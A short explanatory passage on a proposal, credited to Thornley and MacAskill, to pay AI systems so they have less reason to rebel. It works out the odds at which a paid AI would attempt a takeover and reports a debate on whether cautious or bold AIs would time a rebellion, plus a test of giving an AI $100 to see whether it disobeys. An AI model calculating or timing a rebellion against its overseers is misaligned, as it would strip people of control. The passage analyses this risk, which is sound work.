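The desire for a little more matters most when an AI can satisfy it at little risk to itself. If the AI is certain of pay worth $800 and would lose it all in a failed rebellion, it will rebel only if its chance of success is above about 99.97 per cent. A sufficiently powerful AI might be that confident, and Thornley and MacAskill concede that payments would not restrain it. They hope people can first pay less powerful AIs to reveal any unintended goals and help make their successors safe.

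Critics worry that a cautious AI would accept its pay until it was almost sure a rebellion would succeed, whereas a bolder one might rebel too early, fail, and alert people to the danger. Defenders reply that an early rebellion might succeed, and that there are safer ways to get evidence of the danger. For example, people could give an AI $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, promise not to punish it if it disobeys, and see what it does. One critic still thought a failed takeover would convince far more people of the danger than an AI misspending $100 would.
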